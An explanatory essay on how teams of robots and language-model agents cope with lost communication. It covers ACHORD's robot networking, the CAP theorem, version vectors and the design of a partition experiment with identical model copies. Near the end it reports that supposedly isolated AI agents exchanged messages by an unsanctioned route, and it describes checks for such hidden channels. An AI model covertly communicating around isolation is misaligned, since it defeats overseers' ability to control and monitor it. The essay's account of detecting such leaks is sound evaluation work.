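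In one test, GPT-5, the stronger model, did much worse than DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's Judge to trust the agent whose answers it was checking, then put errors into those answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system kept 71% of its successes because the Judge often ignored the instruction and objected. With GPT-5, the Judge followed the instruction and rarely sent an answer back, and the system kept 6%. MetaGPT, which has no loop for sending answers back, kept none with either model. Developers who tell copies to accept each other's reports may therefore disable the check that would have caught a corrupted one.

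## Partition and reunion in robot teams

Most of the office and coding runs ended soon after the fault, before the agents could reconnect. When a link fails for ten minutes and then returns, the agents on each side have finished tasks, made discoveries and changed plans without the others, and they have to reconcile all of it. Teams of robots that explore underground have long faced this problem because rock blocks radio signals.

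### The Subterranean Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Subterranean Challenge from 2018 to 2021. According to Rouček's *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), mobile robots had to search an unknown underground site and report certain objects, and the score depended on how many they found and how accurately they located them. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) adds that each team could have one human supervisor who interacted directly with the robots.

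In the urban round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, robots from the Australian team CSIRO Data61 lost contact with their base for up to ten minutes, alone or in small groups, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021). Robots from another team, MARBLE, continued the mission whenever they lost contact. When two of them came back into range, they exchanged information about where they had been and where they planned to go next, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023).

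Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022) document a third team's communication system in more detail in *ACHORD*. Their team, CoSTAR, used three four-legged robots and three wheeled ones, so the six were not all copies of each other. The mix was probably an advantage, since mixed robot types were crucial to team performance according to an analysis of the final summarized in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024). The breaks in communication also occurred naturally, and there are no matching runs in which the links held.

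### How ACHORD handled lost contact

Every robot kept a map of places and the routes between them, which Saboia and colleagues call an information roadmap. It marked the edges of unexplored space, the places robots had visited, the signal strength at various points, and the small radios that robots had dropped to extend the network. Each robot could carry up to six of these radios.

A robot also kept a queue of outgoing messages for each topic, and deleted a message only after the receiver confirmed receipt. Map updates had to arrive in order, while reports of found objects had to arrive but could do so in any order. Urgent data, such as the positions of two robots about to collide, went over a separate protocol without this queue, presumably because a ten-minute-old position doesn't help robots avoid a collision.

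Once more than 300 kilobytes were waiting in the queues, a robot stopped exploring to restore contact. It headed for the nearest place where the signal was at least 20 decibels above the noise, or 100 times as strong. If the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes on the way, the robot resumed exploring. Otherwise it waited at that place, and if the backlog had not shrunk after 60 seconds, it moved to another place with a strong signal, closer to the base.

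This rule depends on how much unshared data a robot holds, so a robot with nothing to report can stay away. The limit is only 300 kilobytes, which a robot recording one megabyte of such data per minute would reach after 18 seconds without contact. At the robots' peak data rates, sending 300 kilobytes takes about a fifth of a second, so a backlog that persists usually means a bad link.

The robots that Saboia and colleagues describe explicitly coordinated one kind of task, dropping radios. A robot about to drop a radio marked the planned drop on its roadmap, and another robot that saw the mark skipped its own drop if the two radios would cover much the same area. Two robots without contact could not see each other's marks, so both might have dropped radios in that area. Saboia and colleagues do not describe a general method for reassigning tasks when a robot stops communicating.

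When robots met or returned to the base, they merged their roadmaps and favored the more recent data where the roadmaps differed. This is sensible for signal strength because a new measurement replaces an old one. The robots could also update old measurements with a formula in which signal strength falls by about 11.5 decibels each time the distance to the transmitter doubles.

Saboia and colleagues report results from a limestone mine and from three days on the course of the DARPA final:

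| | Mine | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time exploring | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| Robots | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Radios dropped | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Longest time a robot could not send data to the base | 813 s | 49 s | 1,058 s | 98 s |
| Greatest distance from the base without losing contact | 173 m | 70 m | 86 m | 68 m |

On day 2, one robot delivered no data for almost 18 minutes, more than half of the run. Robots have to leave radio range to explore beyond the last dropped radio, so a gap like this is not necessarily a failure. In one case a robot got stuck out of range, and a second robot relayed its data, which the team would otherwise have lost.

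On day 1, found-object reports had to arrive in order, which led to large queues and to congestion even after contact returned. The queues were much smaller on day 2, when the reports could arrive in any order. But the team also had two fewer robots that day and dropped five more radios, so the change in ordering may explain only part of the improvement.

Saboia and colleagues reported results about the network but little about coordination. They did not measure how often two robots explored the same passage, or how long reunited robots took to agree on what to do next.

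### Crashed or cut off

When a robot or an AI copy goes silent, its teammates can't tell from the silence whether it has crashed or only lost its link, so any rule they follow will make them act the same way in both cases. Hu and colleagues mention a drone search in which the other drones may have to redistribute the area of one that loses its link. If that drone is still flying, it and its teammates will search the same area.

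Waiting changes the odds but never settles the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of silences come from a crash and 95% from a lost link, and that one lost link in ten lasts longer than 15 minutes. After 15 minutes of silence, the probability of a crash is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1) = 34%

If only one lost link in a hundred lasts longer than 30 minutes, the probability after 30 minutes is 84%. A team can therefore choose how long to wait by weighing duplicated work against delay, but it needs to know how long its outages usually last.

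Under the CAP theorem, no system that shares data between machines can guarantee consistency (every read returns the latest completed write), availability (every working machine answers every request) and partition tolerance (the system keeps its guarantees even if messages between machines get lost) all at once. A partition therefore forces a choice between consistency and availability. Eric Brewer conjectured the theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002.

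To prove this, suppose a partition separates two machines that both store the owner of task 5. A client changes the owner from C to A on one machine, which must accept the change to be available. Another client then asks the other machine who owns task 5. The change has not reached that machine, so it must either answer "C", which is out of date, or refuse to answer.

Designers can't choose to have no partitions, only what each side does while one lasts, so the theorem's common summary, "pick two of three", is misleading. Many databases let a side accept changes only if it has more than half of the machines. If five machines split three and two, the three keep accepting changes and the two stop. If four split evenly, neither side has a majority and both stop.

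### Four copies and eight tasks

Suppose four copies, A, B, C and D, have eight tasks left. A and B own tasks 1 to 4, and C and D own tasks 5 to 8. Each task takes a copy one hour. Then a partition separates A and B from C and D, for example because an experimenter added firewall rules.

If each side assumes that the other has crashed and takes over everything, up to eight tasks are done twice. If each side keeps to its own share, there is no duplication, but a dead side's four tasks wait until somebody notices. The copies can also combine the two policies by finishing their own share before they take over the rest:

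| | Link down for 2 hours | Link down for 4 hours | C and D have crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over everything | 4 tasks done, each twice | 8 tasks done, each twice | A and B finish all 8 in 4 hours |
| Keep to own share | 8 tasks done once | 8 tasks done once | 4 tasks wait |
| Own share first, then the rest | 8 tasks done once | 8 tasks done, each twice | A and B finish all 8 in 4 hours |

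The first row assumes that both sides start at the top of the list, as copies with the same habits may well do. Under that assumption, having each side start with its own share is never worse than having both take over everything at once, and it gives the link two hours to recover before any duplication begins. Each hour after that adds four duplicated tasks.

This policy requires the copies to have agreed on their shares before losing contact, as they would under a locker-room agreement. If the eight tasks are payments, each side should instead make only the payments in its own share and leave a failed side's payments until later.

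### Resynchronization step by step

Suppose the copies use the combined policy and the link returns after three hours. By then A has redone task 5, which C had already finished. The two sides now have different but accurate records of what happened.

When robots reconnect, they first have to exchange histories, and a fixed rule can handle this whole step. Sending everything would work, but it wastes time if both sides already have most of the data. CSIRO's robots periodically broadcast a list of the data they held, then requested whatever they lacked from robots in range. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar exchange between the memory stores of AI agents, in which each store sends a short summary and then fetches the updates it is missing. In a simulation with 12 stores and 10% of deliveries lost, agreement fell to 0.117, where 1 means that all stores agree. One round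 of summaries brought it back to 1.

Next, the copies must identify which changes were concurrent, meaning that each side made its change without knowing about the other's. They can do this without relying on clocks by using version vectors, which D. Stott Parker and colleagues introduced in 1983. Each record carries one counter per copy, and a copy raises its own counter whenever it changes the record. If every counter in one version is at least as high as the matching counter in the other, the first version includes all the changes in the second and can replace it. If each version has at least one counter that is higher than the other's, the changes were concurrent.

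With the counters in the order A, B, C, D, the record of task 5 might develop like this:

| Event | Version vector |
|---|---|
| C claims the task before the break | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| C finishes it during the break | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| A takes it over and finishes it during the break | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| A writes a merged record after the break | (2, 0, 2, 0) |

C's vector is higher in the third position and A's is higher in the first, so the two results are independent. To label the merged record, A takes the higher number in each position and then adds one to its own counter. The new vector is at least as high as both old ones in every position, so every copy will accept it as newer. ACHORD's rule of favoring recent data would have kept A's result, because A finished later, and nobody would have noticed that C's result existed.

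A fixed rule should also compare the vectors, but this reveals only conflicts within one record. If A renames a function in task 2 and D writes code in task 7 that calls it by the old name, the program breaks, but neither record shows a conflict. Someone has to run the tests or read both changes to find the problem.

Version checks cannot detect an agent that reasons from old text, either. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), one of four agents worked from an early snapshot of a shared record but submitted its changes under the current version number, so the check passed. Surprisingly, groups with only up-to-date agents corrupted the record more often. Those agents had all read the same intermediate state and proposed redundant changes to the same step, while the outdated agent worked on something else. All four agents wrote to one record, which the system is not meant for, so the result is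 weak evidence about normal use.

The copies can then merge whatever is compatible. Lists of finished tasks or discovered objects are easy to merge, because the merged list contains everything on either list. Updates can arrive in any order, or more than once, without changing the result. Software engineers call data that merges this way a conflict-free replicated data type. The robots in *MEF-Explore* (2025) likewise merge their maps by a fixed rule whenever they come close enough for a fast connection. But the rule also preserves errors, such as one agent's false detection that stayed on the shared map in *AgentComm-Bench* after every merge.

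Lovén and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in 30 trials with memory stores on three separate machines. Each claim in an agent's memory has a status, from "active" through "deprecated" and "overruled" to "revoked". The two sides of a partition received different status changes for the same claim. After the partition ended, each store collected all the changes and adopted the status furthest along the scale. All three stores ended with the same status in all 30 trials, compared with 11 if each store kept the change that arrived last.

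The perfect score is mathematically guaranteed once every store has every change. The comparison also favors the method because the other stores kept the last change to arrive. If they had kept the change with the latest time stamp, they would have agreed too, though they would have lost the other change. Scripts made the changes, not language models, and the researchers created the partition by not delivering updates across it.

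The real conflicts that remain, such as the clashing rounding plans in the test by Mieczkowski and colleagues, usually need judgment. A fixed rule can pick one version, but choosing the better one requires understanding the task. Lovén and colleagues use a small language model to detect contradictions, such as one claim that companies must keep customer data for seven years and another that they must delete it after two. On 104 constructed pairs of claims, their procedure found 96% of the contradictions, and about a quarter of its conflict flags were false alarms. The procedure keeps both claims and marks the conflict without choosing between them.

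If every copy settles the conflicts for itself, the copies may end up disagreeing again. In Lovén and colleagues' system, the order in which updates arrive doesn't affect the status of each claim, but it can affect the links between claims, because each store checks a new claim against what it already holds. It is safer to let one copy, such as the one with the lowest number, settle each conflict and send its decision to the others.

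Finally, the copies need a new plan. A fixed rule can divide the unfinished tasks and give the plan a higher version number, so that a copy with the old plan knows to replace it. The copies need judgment if something one side learned has made a task pointless or created new ones. The plan should also cover the next break in contact. In *FlyKites* (2025), robots that meet agree on their next meeting before they separate. A fixed meeting point may be far from where the robots are needed. So the method in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) schedules times for communication but lets each robot estimate the effort needed to restore contact and skip the trip if it is too great.

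### Falling back on an earlier plan

The obvious choice for an agent that loses contact is to continue with its last plan. In September 2026, Koirala and Campbell tested this in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, using simulated robots that have to reach their goals without colliding. The robots differ in size and goal, but they all run the same trained program, so they are copies in the sense used here. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbor and relies on messages for information about the others.

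At every step, a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and plans again, starting from the previous sequence. It uses any messages it receives to adjust the plan. If none arrive, it continues with the earlier plan and can still adjust it based on its own observations.

With messages, 97% of the robots in groups of four reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% in a version without communication. Koirala and Campbell then switched off all messages for part of each run, without warning the robots or having trained them for it. In the example runs they show, all robots reached their goals when messages were missing 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. In a larger test, with 50 runs at each level, the success rate fell gradually as messages were missing for more of the time.

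Koirala and Campbell do not say whether the missing steps came in one block or were scattered over the run. If they were scattered at random, a message would get through every four steps on average with 75% of steps missing, and every twenty steps with 95% missing. The robots at 75% would then have needed their old plan only briefly, and a single long break could be much harder. Reunion is also easy in this task because the next message describes the current situation, so the robots have no histories to reconcile.

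Control engineers apply the same idea to machines that a language model supervises. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) sets out a model in which a fast conventional controller runs the machine and a language model occasionally changes the controller's settings. If a call to the language model fails, the controller keeps the last settings, as it would after a lost packet. This is the "to hold" strategy again, with the same risk of acting on outdated settings.

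### Partition experiments with language-model agents

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that split a group of language-model agents, let both sides keep working and then reconnected them. *MA-Mesh* (2026) includes network failures in its tests, but it simulates them the same way as hardware faults and crashes, by terminating the agent, so no agent keeps working out of contact and returns with its own results.

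*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) reports the nearest published test, a set of experiments on groups with changing membership. Each group had ten rounds to agree on how many workers a business needs, with the relevant facts spread among its members. Gao used six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude families. A group succeeded if its final answer was within one worker of the correct number for each role and its members also agreed to within one worker.

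When one member restarted partway through, groups succeeded in 41 of 48 runs if the others received an announcement and in 38 of 48 if they did not. Groups without any change succeeded in 43 of 48. With only eight runs per model in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. The restarted member did no separate work while it was away, so the group had nothing to merge when it came back.

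Gao's results for members who left for good show how much of a lost teammate's knowledge a group can keep. When the member left silently, the remaining agents succeeded in 41 of 48 runs if it had explained its reasoning beforehand, and in 20 if it had sent only numbers. Announcing the departure lowered these counts to 32 and 14. Gao does not explain the drop, but the agents may have given less weight to facts from a member they knew had left, even though the facts were still true.

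## Designing a test with identical copies

To test reunion, an experimenter must give the copies on both sides of a broken link something to do, then restore the link and record what happens. Published experiments already include most of the components of such a test.

### Four copies and twelve tasks

Suppose four copies of one model (A, B, C and D) each run on a separate virtual machine in an isolated network. They get the same prompt, which assigns no roles or leader, and can message each other only through an interceptor. Together they must produce twelve numbered results. Each copy holds one data file that the others cannot open.

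- Tasks 1 to 8 use only material that every copy has, so any copy can do them alone.
- Task 9 needs figures from A's and B's files, and task 10 needs figures from C's and D's.
- Task 11 needs figures from A's and C's files, and task 12 needs figures from B's and D's.

A partition that separates copies A and B from copies C and D makes tasks 11 and 12 impossible until it ends, but the other ten can still be done. If the copies finish only six of those ten, they missed the other four because of how they reacted to the break, not because they lacked information.

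The experimenter should shuffle the names, the files and the order of the task list in every run. Abrahamsson and colleagues shuffled the tasks so that an agent could infer nothing about its task from its position. The copies need names to address each other, but they can also use names to settle ties, for instance alphabetically. A report on how well copies organize themselves should mention that they had this help.

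The first round of experiments would use one impairment at a time:

| Impairment | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Latency | Every message arrives three turns late |
| Loss | 30% of whole messages disappear |
| Partition | A–B and C–D lose contact for 20 minutes |
| Corruption | 10% of messages arrive with one task number changed |

Testing impairments in combination makes sense only after testing each one alone, because measuring their interaction requires the separate results. If latency alone lowers the success rate by 10 points, message loss alone by 12 and both together by 30, the extra 8 points come from the interaction.

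The partition should start once the copies have agreed on a plan, not at a fixed time, because some groups will take longer to agree. In a separate set of runs, it should start before the first message, to test how the copies divide work when they have never exchanged messages.

### Controls

In the clean condition, messages pass through the same interceptor unchanged, as in the matched runs by Zhou and colleagues.

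The experimenter can create the condition without a channel by removing the function for sending messages, which also changes the prompt, or by keeping the function and delivering nothing. Abrahamsson and colleagues tried the equivalent of both with their shared storage. When they gave each copy of GPT-6 Astra private storage that looked the same, the number of runs in which both agents solved the joint calculation fell from 49 of 50 to 0. In a second version, which another researcher built independently, it fell from 47 of 50 to 0.

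The agents with private storage also kept looking for the missing number. In the original version, they used the storage 6.2 times each instead of 5.0, and in the second, 8.5 times instead of 5.3. A silent channel can therefore deprive copies of information and also make them do extra work, and running both forms would show how much.

The baseline for the collaboration tax is a single agent with all four files and all twelve tasks. It should have the same total number of tokens as the group but more time, since it cannot work on four tasks at once.

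The last control is a team that mixes models, to separate the effect of being copies from the effect of being a team. Comparing four copies of model X with a team of two X and two Y is not enough, because Y may simply be the weaker model. The experimenter also needs four copies of Y, and can then compare the mixed team with the average of the two uniform teams. With invented success rates:

| | Four X | Four Y | Average of uniform teams | Two X and two Y |
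|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean channel | 70% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Partition | 40% | 30% | 35% | 38% |

Here, copies score 8 points higher than the mixed team while the channel works, but the partition lowers their score by 25 points and the mixed team's by only 14. A result like this would suggest that copies coordinate well when they can talk but collide when they cannot. The experimenter should also vary which models end up on the same side of the partition. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not test mixed teams, so their results cannot separate these effects.

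### Three measures on one log

The following log is invented. Tasks take six to eight minutes each.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | All four accept a plan: A does 1, 2 and 9, B does 3, 4 and 12, C does 5, 6 and 11, D does 7, 8 and 10 |
| 10 | The copies have finished 1, 3, 5 and 7. The link between A–B and C–D breaks |
| 11 | A starts 2, B starts 4, C starts 6, D starts 8 |
| 18 | All four finish. A starts 9, B starts 8, C starts 4, D starts 10 |
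| 26 | All four finish and wait |
| 30 | The link returns |
| 33 | B sends a task list that wrongly marks 12 as finished |
| 36 | All four copies now have the same task list |
| 37 | C starts 11 |
| 43 | C finishes 11, and the run ends |

**Resynchronization** is the time from reconnection until all four task lists agree and stay the same for, say, two turns. In the log this takes 36 − 30 = 6 minutes. But the copies agree on a list that is wrong about task 12 and never reach a correct one, so the experimenter should also record the time to a correct list. Leaving out runs that never reach one would make the group look faster than it is. It is better to report the share of such runs and count them in the median as longer than the time limit.

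Asking the copies for their lists during the run could change the result by reminding them to check for messages. The experimenter can instead duplicate a copy's context, question the duplicate and then discard it. Abrahamsson and colleagues similarly kept the labels from a small monitoring model out of their agents' prompts.

**Division of labor** has two measures, the share of tasks that more than one copy did and the share that no copy did. Here, two copies did task 4 and two did task 8, so 2 of the 12 tasks (17%) were duplicated. Nobody did task 12, so 8% were missed. If some tasks are much longer than others, the experimenter can weight them by how long they take in clean runs. A copy that deliberately checks a teammate's result is not duplicating work, so the log has to show whether a copy was checking a task or redoing it. The experimenter also needs to measure both shares in the clean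 runs, since self-organized copies duplicate work even over a perfect channel.

**Plan keeping** is the share of task starts that fit the last agreed plan, counted from the start of the fault until the copies agree on a new plan. The log has nine starts after minute 10, and seven of them (78%) fit the plan. If the copies chose tasks at random, about 25% would fit, because the plan gives each copy a quarter of the tasks.

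A low share is not always bad. B left the plan at minute 18 because its remaining task needed figures from D, which it could not get. If the plan had included a rule for lost contact, such as taking over the other side's tasks, B's choice would have counted as following the plan. The measure also misses omissions. B's failure to do task 12 after minute 30 does not lower the 78%, and is recorded only among the tasks that nobody did.

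### Comparison with cooperative resilience

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. For one disruption and one indicator of welfare, the score is

J = (tᵢ + F · Δt_f + G · Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

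where tᵢ is the time at which the disruption begins, Δt_f the time from then until performance is at its lowest, and Δt_r the time from there to the end of the recovery period. F and G are the group's total performance in these two periods, each divided by that of an undisturbed group. A group that loses nothing scores 1.

To apply this to the log, take the number of different tasks finished as the indicator, and suppose that a clean run finishes all twelve at minute 26. Until then the two groups are level, so F = 1. From minute 26 to 43 the disturbed group has finished 10 tasks and the clean group 12, so G = 0.83 and

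J = (10 + 1 · 16 + 0.83 · 17) / 43 = 0.93

The group looks almost unharmed, although it did two tasks twice and ended with a false task list. The score also depends on how long the run lasted before the fault. If the copies had spent an extra hour reading at the start, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been 0.97.

More indicators would help. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, use four and combine them with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6. (The formula for each indicator in the 2025 paper seems to contain a slip. It multiplies by the length of each period twice, so an undisturbed group would generally not score 1. The 2024 version does not have this problem.)

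In the 2025 experiment, groups of people or GPT-4 agents harvested apples that grew back only if they left some on the tree. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues disrupted the groups by removing apples rather than messages, and ran each kind of group with and without communication. Communication made the GPT-4 groups more resilient at every level of disruption, while the human groups were already resilient and gained only a little.

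These groups also behaved differently without any disruption, so the researchers measured all of them against one shared baseline. For copies and mixed teams, a shared baseline would mix the effect of the fault with differences already present on a clean channel. Separate baselines would hide that one team is worse to begin with. Reporting each team's clean and impaired results side by side avoids both problems.

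The resilience score has one advantage over the three measures. It is higher for groups that handle later disruptions in a run better than earlier ones. An experimenter who breaks the link three times in one run could look for the same improvement by plotting the resynchronization time after each break.

### Checking the fault and the settings

The interceptor should record when a copy sent a message, when the receiving program got it, and when its text first appeared in the receiver's prompt. The third time is needed because a message can wait in a queue before it reaches the model. Comparing the text at both ends confirms that a corrupted message arrived corrupted.

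A run in which the fault did not occur cannot measure the fault's effect, but discarding runs can distort the result. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' conditions, 22 of 50 runs with GPT-5.4 mini were invalid because the model's replies did not fit the required format. Agents read each other's results in 7 of the remaining 28 runs, or 25%. Depending on what would have happened in the invalid runs, the true rate could be from 14% (7 of 50) to 58% (29 of 50). In a later condition with the same problem, about half of the rejected replies began with an attempt to save a result, so the format rule had removed many agents that were about to share something. Reporting both limits takes little effort and shows readers how much the discarded runs could change the result.

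The experimenter should specify delays in turns as well as seconds. To convert between them, the experimenter measures the typical length of a turn in clean runs. If a turn typically takes 10 seconds, a delay of three turns is 30 seconds. This is harder with a mixed team because a fast model may complete five turns while a slow one completes two. Runs with long delays need to be longer, or they will end before the effects of the delays appear.

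The prompt should also vary. On both clean and impaired channels, some groups should be told that their link may be unreliable and others should not, which makes four conditions. Berdoz and colleagues' false warning about malicious agents shows why the clean runs need both versions. Either all the copies or none should be told that they are copies, because knowing this made play worse in Hayler and colleagues' experiments. Hayler and colleagues also found that translating the cat-and-dog game into German, or renaming "light on" and "light off" as red and blue, changed some models' choices even though the payoffs were the same. Repeating the main comparison with a second wording would show whether the result depends on such details.

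Less visible settings can affect results as much as a fault does. Abrahamsson and colleagues sent the same fifty requests to GPT-5.4 mini directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Every direct reply contained one action, as the instructions required, but 7 of the 50 forwarded replies contained several. If the clean runs used one route and the impaired runs the other, this difference could be mistaken for an effect of the channel. Providers also update their models, so the experimenter should run all conditions in random order over the same days.

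Abrahamsson and colleagues fixed the design of their later tests before collecting data and exchanged a digital fingerprint of the design file, which would reveal any change. The same method would keep an experimenter from choosing the measure or exclusion rule after seeing which gives the clearer result.

### How many runs

Language models vary from run to run, so a few runs per condition cannot show whether an impairment matters. Suppose that a group succeeds in 60% of runs over a clean channel and 40% over a lossy one. The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* gives a standard formula, from a 1981 textbook by Fleiss, for the number of runs needed in each condition:

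n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With 0.6 and 0.4,

n = [1.96 · √0.5 + 0.84 · √0.48]² / 0.2² = 3.87 / 0.04 ≈ 97

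The clean channel and the four impairments therefore need about 485 runs. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives 99 runs per condition for the same fall from 60% to 40%, 24 for a fall from 60% to 20%, and 389 for a fall from 60% to 50%. By the same approximation, 50 runs per condition would detect the fall from 60% to 40% about half the time, and ten runs per condition would detect it about 14% of the time.

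Comparing copies with a mixed team takes more runs, because the experimenter has to measure a difference between two differences. Showing that a partition lowers the copies' score by 20 points more than a mixed team's takes about 190 runs in each of four conditions. Testing several impairments also raises the risk of a false alarm. With four comparisons at the 5% level, that risk can approach 20% unless the experimenter corrects for it, as Zhou and colleagues did.

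*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends far fewer runs, about 9 per agent to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points and 36 to detect 1 point. But each of those runs produces a percentage score, which varies far less than a single success or failure. In both calculations, halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

The figure of 97 also assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task resemble each other more than runs of different tasks do. Using the same tasks in every condition cancels differences in difficulty, but a fault may still hurt some tasks more than others. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tasks, with all their runs, from the data. The report AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards agency, instead describes a statistical model that estimates how much of the variation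 comes from the difficulty of individual test items. With a fixed budget, running 97 versions of the twelve-task job once per condition would support a broader conclusion than running ten versions ten times each.

### Closing the other routes

Breaking the network link separates the copies only if they have no other way to exchange information. A shared folder or code repository is an obvious route. Less obvious routes include a log that every copy can read, a cache of downloaded files, or an outside website where one copy can leave text that another can find. In August 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages by an unsanctioned route.

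Copies can use such a route without looking for each other. No prompt in Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs mentioned other agents, but in 493 of the 501 runs where a list of saved entries included one from another agent, some agent read another's entry. They recommend giving each agent separate storage unless sharing is intended, and otherwise logging who wrote each entry. The partition test needs the same rule for every shared resource, so the experimenter should close whatever the task does not require and record all traffic to the rest, including the server that runs the model. The experimenter should also delete all files between runs so that a note from one run cannot reach the copies in the next.

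A simple way to check the partition is to place a different random word in each copy's data file. If A's word turns up in C's context during the partition, a route is still open. This check detects only copied text, so it would miss anything a copy paraphrased.

Copies share habits, so they can behave similarly on both sides of the break even without a leak. In one set of 50 runs by Abrahamsson and colleagues, there were 17 in which agents read entries written by other agents, although no agent had looked at the list of entries. Most of these agents had saved a number under a common name such as "calc" and later read that entry back, thinking it was still their own, after another copy had overwritten it. When the researchers excluded agents that read back a name they had used themselves, only two of the 17 runs remained.

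The experimenter can measure how much agreement comes from shared habits by comparing copies from different runs of the same task, such as A in run 1 and C in run 2, which had no way to communicate. If A and C choose the same file names in 30% of these comparisons and in 32% of cases where a partition separates them within a run, shared habits explain nearly all of the agreement. A rate of 80% during the partition would suggest that the copies could still communicate or had agreed on something before it began. The experimenter can check the message log for an earlier agreement.
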